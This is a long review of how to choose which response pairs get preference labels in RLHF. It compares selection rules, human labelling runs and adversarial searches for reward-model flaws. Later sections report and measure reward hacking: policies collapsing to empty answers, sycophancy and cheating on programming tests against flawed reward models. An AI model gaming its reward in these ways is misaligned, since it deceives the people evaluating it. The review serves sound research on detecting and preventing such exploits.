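| Response | Average score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Z | 2 | −1 to 5 |

The first rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the top of one response's range minus the bottom of the other's. The gap is 5.5 for X over Z, 4.5 for Z over Y and 4 for X over Y, so DeltaUCB picks X and Z. The paper's version of infomax would pick Y and Z, because Y's chance of beating Z could be anything from 1% to 92%.

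The second rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for each response from that response's range and takes the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and takes the response with the lowest. In this example, it would pair X with Y a little over half the time, and the other pairs would include Z.

The table shows how much training on each dataset improved the starting model. RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models, and the DPO column averages four benchmarks for the policy. The last two columns give the judge's average scores, out of five, for the preferred and rejected responses in each dataset.

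| Rule | RewardBench 2 | DPO average | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences smaller than 0.02 on RewardBench 2, or 0.008 on the DPO average, as noise.

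#### What helped the policy

DPO makes the policy more likely to write the preferred response in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one. Infomax mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality made their scores uncertain. Even the preferred responses in its pairs were mediocre, so the policy learned from poor examples. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, which gave the policy little contrast to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired good responses with bad ones. With 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs, DPO produced better policies than with 60,000 random pairs.

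These gains don't show that the labels revealed any errors. The highest DPO average, +0.137, came from a method that used no labels. It always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and treated the larger model's answer as preferred. The same dataset produced by far the worst reward model, with a gain of only +0.100 on RewardBench 2. An improvement under DPO is therefore weak evidence that the labels collected under a rule capture the judge's preferences.

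The advantage of the quality-gap rules also depended on the training algorithm. SimPO, like DPO, trains a policy directly on labelled pairs. With SimPO, random selection gained 0.166, DRTS 0.181 and DeltaUCB 0.175. Both leads over random selection are no larger than the typical variation between SimPO runs, about 0.015. Switching from DPO to SimPO under random selection improved results more than any change of rule did under DPO.

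The choice of candidate responses mattered even more. When Melikidze and colleagues removed the 15 smallest of the 30 models from the pool, the DPO gain from DRTS fell from +0.112 to +0.017, because the weak models had been providing the contrast between responses. A policy that writes all its own candidates would probably produce much less contrast than 30 different models, so these gains may not carry over to a changing policy.

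#### Whether the reward model improved

Infomax scored 0.019 higher than random selection on RewardBench 2, a difference that is within the stated noise and could also be due to tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the one that scored best on the same benchmarks. Random selection had no such settings. When they repeated runs with different seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.011 for DeltaUCB and 0.025 for DRTS. With that much variation, the best of 12 runs would be 0.02 to 0.04 above the average even if the settings made no difference.

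DeltaUCB's lead of 0.061 is harder to dismiss, but it almost disappeared in repeat runs. Over five seeds, DeltaUCB averaged +0.282 and DRTS +0.277, compared with +0.278 for random selection. DeltaUCB's drop is about five times its standard deviation, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The repeats may have used different settings, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Results on three other sets of prompts suggest a smaller advantage. DeltaUCB beat random selection on all three, by 0.023 to 0.039. Infomax beat random selection on two but lost to it by 0.054 on the largest set. DeltaUCB plausibly offers a modest benefit, while the evidence for and against infomax is about even.

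### Labelling confident predictions

*Random Is Hard to Beat* adapted a two-stage rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. The rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The model predicts the outcome of these pairs most confidently, so the second stage is the reverse of uncertainty sampling.

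The second stage is meant to catch confident mistakes. Each DPO label moves the predicted gap by an amount that depends on how surprising the label is. If the model gives response A a probability p of winning and the labeller prefers A a fraction q of the time, the average push towards a smaller gap is proportional to p − q. When p and q are both 97%, the labels cancel out on average. When p is 97% but q is only 27%, p − q is 0.70, so the labels shrink the gap on average. The rule therefore helps to the extent that the model is overconfident about the pairs the rule selects.

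*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* checked directly whether the rule finds errors, which few studies do. It compared the model's predictions with GPT-4's labels and found that choosing large gaps turned up many confident mistakes. Choosing by gap also produced better policies. On film reviews, the win rate with 256 labels was 82% when choosing by gap alone and 76% with random selection. With 768 labels, the difference was only two points. On Reddit summaries, the difference was four points with 512 labels. Choosing by entropy alone did about as well as random selection, so the gap accounted for most of the improvement.

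These models had fewer than a billion parameters, and GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and graded the results. The rule also made no difference to the first 128 labels, because the policy starts out identical to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and there are no gaps to rank.

#### Results with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* covered 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with three seeds for each. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them. It did better in all six combinations judged by a GPT-5 model, sometimes by a wide margin. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with random selection and 66% with the two-stage rule.

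It was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time went to generating more candidates and calculating their entropy and implicit rewards. Three more minutes of computing is a lot when a model supplies the labels cheaply, but may be acceptable when people supply them. Selection doesn't have to cause such a delay. The online method of Asghari and colleagues generates 16 responses per prompt whichever pair it labels, so selection adds only the small heads.

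The two-stage rule's clearest benefit was avoiding collapse, in which a policy's accuracy on standard benchmarks falls sharply while the judge may still prefer its responses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, random selection lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while the two-stage rule changed it by less than half a point with either judge.

This benefit rests on very few runs. The averages and their large standard deviations are roughly what one collapsed run out of three would produce. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with the two-stage rule. If each drop reflects one collapsed run, random selection had six collapses in 81 runs and the two-stage rule had three in 81, a difference that chance could easily produce. With Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions, only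 the two-stage rule had a collapse.

One of the collapses shows that choosing pairs carefully can do little when the labeller is wrong. Gemma-2B was training on labels from Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, and its responses kept getting shorter. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet Beaver scored the policy's output above the starting model's more than 70% of the time, possibly because an empty response is harmless. A person would have noticed the problem after reading one random pair, but Beaver's labels would have kept rewarding empty responses whichever pairs a rule chose.

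### Which differences explain the conflict

Different baselines explain some of the conflict. Both rules in *Random Is Hard to Beat* chose from fresh responses by the current policy, so random selection already had the benefit of online training. The paper's finding of no further gain is compatible with the tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues, which includes that benefit. The finding also doesn't contradict their gain from selection, because they labelled pairs on which an ensemble disagreed, while the two-stage rule selected confident predictions for labelling.

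Infomax may have helped Asghari and colleagues but produced poor policies for Melikidze and colleagues because the labels were used to train different things. In the online method, labels train a reward model. The policy then learns from that model's predictions, mostly on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. A labelled pair can be useful even if both responses are mediocre, because the policy gets its good and bad examples elsewhere. Under DPO, the policy learns directly from the labelled pairs. A developer who plans to use DPO therefore needs pairs that are both informative and worth imitating, but infomax selects pairs only for how informative they are.

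The changing policy may explain why infomax did well for Asghari and colleagues after falling behind in the earlier Gemini Nano experiment. As a policy improves, it stops writing many of the poor responses on which infomax might waste labels. Infomax also had 16 candidates to choose from instead of 100, and so fewer odd ones. But Asghari and colleagues didn't test double Thompson sampling, which might have done even better. Liu and colleagues used a form of Thompson sampling with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that changed during training. On a summarisation task, it needed fewer labels than either random selection or the rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Their method also changed other parts of training, so the choice of pairs may account for only some of the reduction.

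The results for double Thompson sampling are harder to reconcile. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that it produced the best reward models, while Melikidze and colleagues found that it produced worse ones than random selection. The difference may come from how each group tested the reward models. Dwaracherla and colleagues used them to pick the best of 100 responses from one model. This requires fine distinctions between good responses, and double Thompson sampling selects good responses to compare. Melikidze and colleagues used RewardBench 2, which covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, where labels that contrast good responses with bad ones may be more useful. Nobody has tested this explanation by scoring the same reward models both ways.

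The disagreement over labelling confident predictions also remains. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* used smaller models and at most 768 labels, and retrained from the starting model after each batch. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used newer models and 10,000 prompts, and kept training the same policy. Resetting the policy probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because choosing large gaps still beat random selection in a small test the earlier paper ran without resets. *Random Is Hard to Beat* argues that strong pretraining makes even random pairs informative enough. But the nine-billion-parameter policy of Asghari and colleagues was larger than any of these models and still gained from selection. The choice of rule more likely explains the different results, though none of the four experiments ran the variance rule and the large-gap rule on the same changing policy.

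## Training runs with human labellers

All four of those comparisons used models as labellers. People have supplied the labels in several large training runs, but the developers wanted to train a good policy rather than compare selection rules, so we can learn little from these runs about which pairs to choose. They are more useful for judging whether fresh human labels help and for finding problems that simulated labellers don't have.

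### Labels collected while the policy trains

Ziegler and colleagues came close to the continuous loop that many simulations assume. While the policy trained, labellers chose the best of four responses sampled from its current version. These on-policy responses were selected at random, with no rule to rank candidates. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. The schedule put most of the labelling early. Halfway through a run, labellers had answered three quarters of the queries that remained at its start.

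The researchers trained the reward model once before policy training and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time after collecting the same number of new labels. If that number was a twentieth of the labels collected during training, the first retraining came after about 50,000 of the policy's two million responses and the last after about 1.55 million. The reward model would then have stayed fixed for the final 450,000 responses.

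They also trained policies with the same number of labels, all on responses from the starting model. Labellers then compared the outputs of the two kinds of policy:

| Task | Labels per policy | Preferred the policy with fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid descriptions | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries. Even 64% is well outside the sampling error for about 1,000 articles, but each policy came from a single training run, and runs varied a lot. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with 30,000 labels beat the one trained with 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Extra labels shouldn't do that much harm, so chance can apparently shift a win rate by ten points or more. The results on both datasets, and the simulations by Christiano and colleagues and by Wolf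 and colleagues, all favour fresh labels. Fresh labels probably did help with summaries, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

#### What the labellers rewarded

Even with fresh labels, the policy learned to copy, and by the end of training it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying kept the summaries truthful, though. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the starting model.

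But accuracy alone does not explain how strongly the labellers preferred copied text. They preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post, which a trivial program could copy, to a summary written by a person 97% of the time. Even after 60,000 labels and 19 retrainings, they preferred the first three sentences to the policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news. A better selection rule would not have helped much, because the same labellers would have judged whichever summaries it chose.

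When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, which also suggests that the labellers shared a habit. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the online set-up, which required labels quickly. By the time the quality checks identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels.

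In another run, a coding mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. Labellers had presumably been seeing the explicit text for hours, so no selection rule was needed to find the fault, but they had no way to alert anyone. The researchers suggest that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as a worker can on a Toyota production line.

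After these experiences, the researchers planned to collect labels in batches. The policy would train against a frozen reward model, people would label a batch of the policy's new responses, and the cycle would repeat. They noted this arrangement would also suit active learning.

### Labels from the best current policy

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a batched process at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. The helpfulness comparisons came in three sets:

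- 44,000 on responses from an initial model
- 52,000 on responses chosen by best-of-N selection, usually with N at 16
- 22,000 on responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks

In the second set, people saw the responses that the reward model scored highest, which is effectively a selection rule. Like double Thompson sampling, this rule can expose a response that the reward model overrates but will rarely show people one that it underrates.

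The researchers wanted labels on high-scoring responses because the reward model was least reliable there. To test this, they divided the labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed on the policy's progress for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other model. The gap may understate the problem, since both models were trained on labels from the same crowdworkers and could share errors. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policy at different stages also did not match the reward model's predictions.

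Bai and colleagues then trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one using only the first set and the other an equal mix of all three. They trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had used the mix.

This is the best evidence from human labels that it matters which policy wrote the responses, because the number of labels was the same, but there was only one run of each kind. Two thirds of the mix came from two kinds of improved model, best-of-16 and reinforcement-learning policies, so we can't tell whether labels on the second kind added anything to labels on the first. The researchers also warn that the crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which would favour the later labels.

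The harmlessness data held few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, because crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two, which made conversations steadily worse. Choosing more carefully which outputs to label could not have filled this gap. The reinforcement-learning stage added no harmlessness labels. Earlier in the project, many policies had started recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range that people had labelled. The researchers concluded that labellers should in future choose the best response, so that the data would include good replies.

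### Weekly batches at Meta

The 14 weekly batches behind *Llama 2* grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. A labeller wrote a prompt, then compared responses from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). Meta did this to make the responses more varied. This is a rough form of coverage-based selection without the calculations. It also avoids comparing two responses from one drifted policy, which may share the same fault.

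Meta says that fresh labels kept the reward model accurate, but its account of the labelling doesn't compare that model with one trained only on early batches. The account therefore shows that a large developer thought fresh labels were worth buying, but doesn't measure how much they helped.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target areas where it lagged. This method selects prompts rather than outputs, and it relies on staff already knowing where the model is weak. Meta trained the reward model on every label collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This split makes sense because responses from an older, weaker model are poor examples for DPO.

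Little public information exists about these choices. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports finding nothing in Meta's follow-up work about how it used preference data, although the Llama 3 report does cover the point about DPO. In the accounts by Ziegler and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and in *Llama 2*, the developers chose the prompts, models and sampling settings. None of these accounts describes ranking candidate pairs by ensemble disagreement or expected information gain. They date from 2019 to 2023, and laboratories may work differently in 2026.

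### Labels that arrive late

Human labels are always somewhat out of date. Even the fast system of Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 queries unanswered at a time. A rule for choosing the next pair had to be applied without those answers, while the policy continued to train.

Freezing the policy while people label solves only part of this, because the policy will produce different responses after the next round of training. No selection rule can find errors on responses that the policy doesn't produce yet.

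### Close pairs and noisy labels

In many simulations, the label always goes to the response that the gold reward model scores higher, however small the difference. People can't distinguish responses that finely, and their task gets harder as the policy improves. In *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that labellers marked as "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply over the 14 batches, because both responses were getting better.

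Bai and colleagues saw a similar trend. Their final reward model agreed with labellers on 74% of test comparisons from the initial model, 70% from best-of-N and 67% from reinforcement-learning policies. Noisier labels may explain only part of the drop, because finer distinctions are also harder for the reward model to learn.

Uncertainty sampling looks for pairs with predictions near 50:50, but labels on some of these pairs provide little information. Suppose a labeller picks the better response 90% of the time when the difference is clear and 55% of the time when it is slight. If the reward model predicts 50:50 for both pairs, one label provides about 0.53 bits of information on the clear pair and 0.007 bits on the close one. The developer would need roughly 70 labels on the close pair to learn as much as from one on the clear pair.

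Bai and colleagues dropped close pairs, meaning every comparison for which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. A developer who did this after uncertainty sampling might throw away a large share of the labels they had paid for. Meta kept the close pairs but trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the labeller's preference was strong. Using the largest margins raised the model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and left its accuracy on the closest pairs at about 54%.

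#### Differences between labellers

Labellers also disagree on ordinary pairs. Researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the team first reviewed its crowdworkers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. A reward model trained on such labels may learn the habits of a small group, and choosing pairs at random does not prevent that.

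Some of those habits were mistaken. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, because few of them checked, although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful. If the reward model learns to reward invented links, having the same people label more pairs is likely to reinforce the error.

Selection rules usually ignore all this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that people who train reward models commonly assume, often without noticing, that labels follow the preference formula. If labellers are less consistent than the formula predicts, a rule that relies on it will overestimate the value of the labels it chooses, perhaps most of all for the pairs it ranks highest.

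### Questions that people find easy

Some rules do better than others at avoiding questions people can't answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compared expected information gain with volume removal, a rule from robotics that tries to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. For a choice between two options, volume removal gives each pair the score

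score = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

where p̄ is again the average predicted preference. The score is highest when p̄ is 0.5, so it ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling on an ensemble's average does. The researchers prove that showing someone the same clip twice also gets the highest possible score, although the answer teaches nothing.

Information gain avoids this because it favours pairs like pair 2 in the earlier example, where each plausible reward function implies a clear answer. If one of these functions is right, the person should find the choice easy.

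The researchers compared information gain and volume removal with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. On all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions easier. Volume removal produced several questions whose two options people could not tell apart. In the simulated tasks, people also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to the information-gain questions.

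The result is good evidence against plain uncertainty sampling with human labellers, though the groups were small and the people had ranked the relevant features beforehand, which would make their answers more consistent. The user study did not include random selection for comparison. In separate simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. It may also work less well for language than for short robot movements, because two reward models can make confident but opposite predictions about a pair of long legal arguments that a labeller cannot tell apart.

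Bıyık and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty for the effort of answering from each question's information gain, and stopping when the result isn't positive for any remaining question. If a developer wants at least 0.1 bits per minute of a labeller's time, pair 2, at 0.40 bits, is worth up to four minutes, and pair 1 is worth less than a second. An option to answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers in the simulations.

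### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

Developers can also save people's time by having a model label the easy pairs. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and used human labels to correct a small share. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to judge most pairs and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and slower language model. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) had the policy label most of its own answers and checked 300 per round with an "oracle".

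Only RLTHF assigned any labelling to people, and those labels apparently came from existing datasets. CoAct has "Human-AI Synergy" in its subtitle, but its oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers.

| Method and test | Judge of the selected pairs | Share selected | Result | Result with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLTHF, helpful and harmless dialogue | People (stored labels) | 6% | 58.1% win rate | 52.5% |
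| RLTHF, Reddit summaries | People (stored labels) | 7% | 62.3% win rate | 59.8% |
| Uncertainty routing, RM-Bench | DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 81.9% accuracy | 77.1% |
| CoAct, school mathematics | GPT-5 with answers | 300 per round | 43.6% accuracy | 34.6% |

#### Correcting an AI judge's labels

RLTHF trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then measures how much higher that model scores the labelled winner of each pair than the loser. The method keeps a label if the gap is large and positive, which suggests the label is right, and reverses it without asking anyone if the gap is large and negative, which suggests it is wrong. People label pairs from the doubtful range in between, starting with those closest to the reversed ones. The reward model then trains on those labels and the most trusted AI labels, and the process repeats.

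People probably wouldn't see pair 3 under this method. If GPT-4o also wrongly prefers A, the reward model agrees with it strongly and the wrong label stays. If GPT-4o correctly prefers B, the reward model disagrees strongly, and the method may reverse a correct label. The main protection is an initial check in which people review a sample of the trusted labels equal to less than 0.1% of the data.

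With RLTHF, 6% to 7% of the human labels produced better policies than all of them did. On the dialogue data the win rates were 58.1% and 55.7%, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of pairs probably explains only part of this result, because RLTHF also repeats each human label several times in training, leaves out doubtful AI labels and finally relabels the whole dataset with its reward model. Without the repetition and filtering, five rounds of chosen human labels raised the reward model's accuracy on the dialogue data only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when both were used. In the random baseline for policy training, human labels simply replaced some of GPT-4o's.

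The labels may also have been unusually clean. The final reward models matched 91.8% of the test labels for dialogue and 89.6% for Reddit summaries, whereas the reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on their own dialogue labels reached at most 74%. RLTHF would probably save less labelling with ordinary human labels.

#### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The routing experiment tests more directly whether uncertainty can be used to find errors. Its reward model, trained on 6,766 preference pairs, measures uncertainty by how poorly those pairs cover a new pair, using a formula much like the coverage rules, so even a confident prediction can count as uncertain.

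The hard pairs in RM-Bench test whether a reward model judges correctly when style is misleading. On these pairs, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing, and DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all the benchmark's pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 65.3%, compared with 59.1% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. Selecting by uncertainty therefore achieved 60% of the gain possible from sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1, and random selection achieved 42%. Selecting by uncertainty still missed many of the errors caused by style, because the reward model made them with high confidence.

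Uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. On another benchmark, RewardBench, evaluation took 540 seconds when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 24% of pairs and 361 seconds when it judged the same number of randomly chosen pairs. People may well be slower on uncertain pairs too.

The benefit was smaller when the researchers used routing to train a policy. With about 9% of pairs routed, the policy won 28.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, compared with 27.7% with random routing and 28.1% with none. Differences this small could be noise. The researchers used the verdicts directly to update the policy but didn't retrain the reward model on them, so the reward model could keep making the same mistakes.

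The researchers suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead. In that run, the 9% came to 10,522 comparisons. At Gleave and Irving's estimate of five minutes per comparison, one person would need nearly 900 hours to label them, and the policy's training would have to pause until the labels were ready.

#### Looking for consistent mistakes

CoAct samples eight answers to each question and treats the most common final answer as correct. It uses part of its oracle budget on questions where the answers vary. It uses the rest on questions where the answers agree but that are far from any question the oracle has already confirmed the policy can answer. Choosing this second group by distance is a coverage rule aimed at errors like pair 3, where agreement is misleading.

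By the fourth round with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing questions for coverage, by distance, turned up errors at a higher rate than either alternative. The policy's preferred answer was wrong on 83% to 87% of the questions chosen this way, compared with 70% to 74% of the least consistent questions from the same group. Random picks from that group had substantially fewer errors.

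Finding the errors helped the policy much less. When trained on the oracle's labels alone, the policy reached 36.4% accuracy on school mathematics with CoAct's choices, 34.6% with random selection and 39.4% with the best rival rule. On harder competition problems, CoAct's choices did no better than random selection. Most of CoAct's lead came from adding the policy's own labels and new practice questions. CoAct also depends on answers that a program can compare, so a developer would need another measure of agreement before using it on summaries or advice.

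## Deliberate searches for errors and random audits

CoAct looked for mistakes among answers that the policy had already written. A developer can also train a separate model to write responses that the reward model overrates, which may expose a flaw before the policy starts to exploit it. But this kind of search doesn't show how many errors remain. The developer can estimate that from a random sample, though it will usually miss a rare failure.

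### Searching where two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under test and R₂ the score from the second one, this adversarial model receives

reward = R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ is above a threshold

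and a much lower reward otherwise. The threshold is the average score of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ between 8 and 12, then kept only the responses with unusually large disagreement.

Four annotators confirmed the errors by comparing 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. They disagreed with the reward model on 100% of the adversarial pairs for the model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for the one with 70 billion and 79% for the one with 340 billion. The flaws were crude and differed between the models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation.

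In one case, an AI judge confirmed far fewer errors than the annotators did. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama 405B rated the adversarial response worse in only 24% of pairs, compared with the annotators' 83%. A pair counted only if the judge gave the same verdict with the responses in either order, which lowers the figure, but the gap is still large.

Ordinary over-optimisation produced fewer of these errors. Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies for three times the optimal number of steps, and annotators confirmed errors in only 18% to 24% of the resulting pairs. The search therefore found flaws that normal training might not have reached in a run of that length.

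#### Training on the errors

The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data without collecting new human labels. Each pair had an adversarial response as the rejected one and an above-average response from the starting model as the preferred one. After two rounds of searching and retraining, the search no longer found adversarial responses.

Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, as rated by AI judges. Their peak quality rose only slightly in a simulated test, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench went from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main benefit was that over-optimisation started later, which average accuracy would barely have shown. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary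 training.

#### Errors that the search avoids

In the simulated test, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on adversarial ones (−0.70). The near-zero correlation fits the weak results for disagreement in Gleave and Irving's replay. Extreme disagreement may be a useful warning even if moderate disagreement isn't, although the search had deliberately favoured responses that the second reward model scored poorly.

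The formula also steers the search away from shared errors. If the average score is 0 and λ is 10, a flattering response that both reward models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18, while gibberish that scores 1 and −1 earns 1 + 10 = 11. Ranking by disagreement only puts an error like pair 3 last, but this search trains the adversarial model to stop producing it. The heavy weight on the second reward model is hard to remove, because equal weights cut the success rate in the simulated test from 93% to 16%. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that every reward model overrates, and Afrin and Shihab proved that no other method using only the scores could reveal them.

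### Searching without a second reward model

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used two policies as a different source of information about quality. They trained one to write the kind of response people prefer and the other, on reversed labels, to write the kind people reject. As the first policy writes, the search chooses from its most probable next words those that lower the reward score, which should result in a good response with a score that is too low. With the second policy, the search chooses words that raise the score, to produce a bad response with a score that is too high.

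This search could find an error shared by a whole ensemble, because it doesn't depend on disagreement among the ensemble's members. It assumes that a response keeps its quality as the search changes its wording. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, rather than people, checked this assumption.

The method was most useful for finding good responses that the reward model underrates, which double Thompson sampling tends to miss. Random edits and prompting a language model to change chosen attributes were about as good at finding overrated responses, but failed to find underrated ones.

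Pathmanathan and Huang added the failures to the training data, which made it about 10% larger. On average, the retrained reward models handled padding, repetition and misspellings better, but they handled capitalised words slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With 512 test pairs each, both falls could be due to chance.

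#### Learning to recognise exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a "hacker" policy against a fixed reward model. A second network, the auditor, learned to recognise the hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal features. During normal training, the auditor then reduced the reward for suspicious responses. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave in to a user's mistaken objection (sycophancy) or cheated on programming tests:

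| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor reduces suspicious rewards | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues say the disagreement search does worse here because its two reward models learned the same biases from the same data. That is plausible, but the hacker's responses improved on the disagreement search by only about four points. Most of the auditor's advantage came from checking every response during training. Retraining the reward model fixes the errors someone found, but the policy can then learn to exploit others.

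The auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model scored both groups about equally. So a reward model's features can contain evidence of an error that its score doesn't reflect, which is encouraging for cases like pair 3. But the auditor has to be trained on relevant examples. Auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length ranked genuine programming responses above cheating ones only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Beigi and colleagues also warn that the method may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data.

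### What an unsuccessful search shows

Developers can test directly for flaws they already know about. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases related to the styles of particular models and the order of answers. A small sample can suggest what else to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes six possible flaws identified from 50 response pairs, including a preference for prestigious language.

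If a search finds nothing, the reward model may be sound or the search may be too weak. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected responses until they scored above the preferred ones. Their search could try 256 edits at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 per response, and a smaller search made reward models look more robust than they were. Training against one kind of attack also often failed to protect against others, though combining several kinds helped. So when Bukharin and colleagues' search stopped working after two rounds, it showed only that the reward model could resist that search.

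Repeated search and retraining still requires people. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can converge on the same errors as they adapt to each other, and recommends anchoring the process in outside preferences.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Labels from a search, or from any rule that favours likely errors, give a misleading error rate. Suppose a policy has written 10,000 outputs and a rule flags 500 of them as uncertain. People check 250 flagged outputs, chosen at random, and find 50 errors. They also check 50 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and find one error. The raw error rate is 51 out of 300, or 17%, but 250 of those 300 labels are for flagged outputs, which make up only 5% of all outputs.

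Weighting corrects this. Each label on a flagged output represents two outputs (500/250), and each label on an unflagged one represents 190 (9,500/50):

estimated errors = 50 × 2 + 1 × 190 = 290

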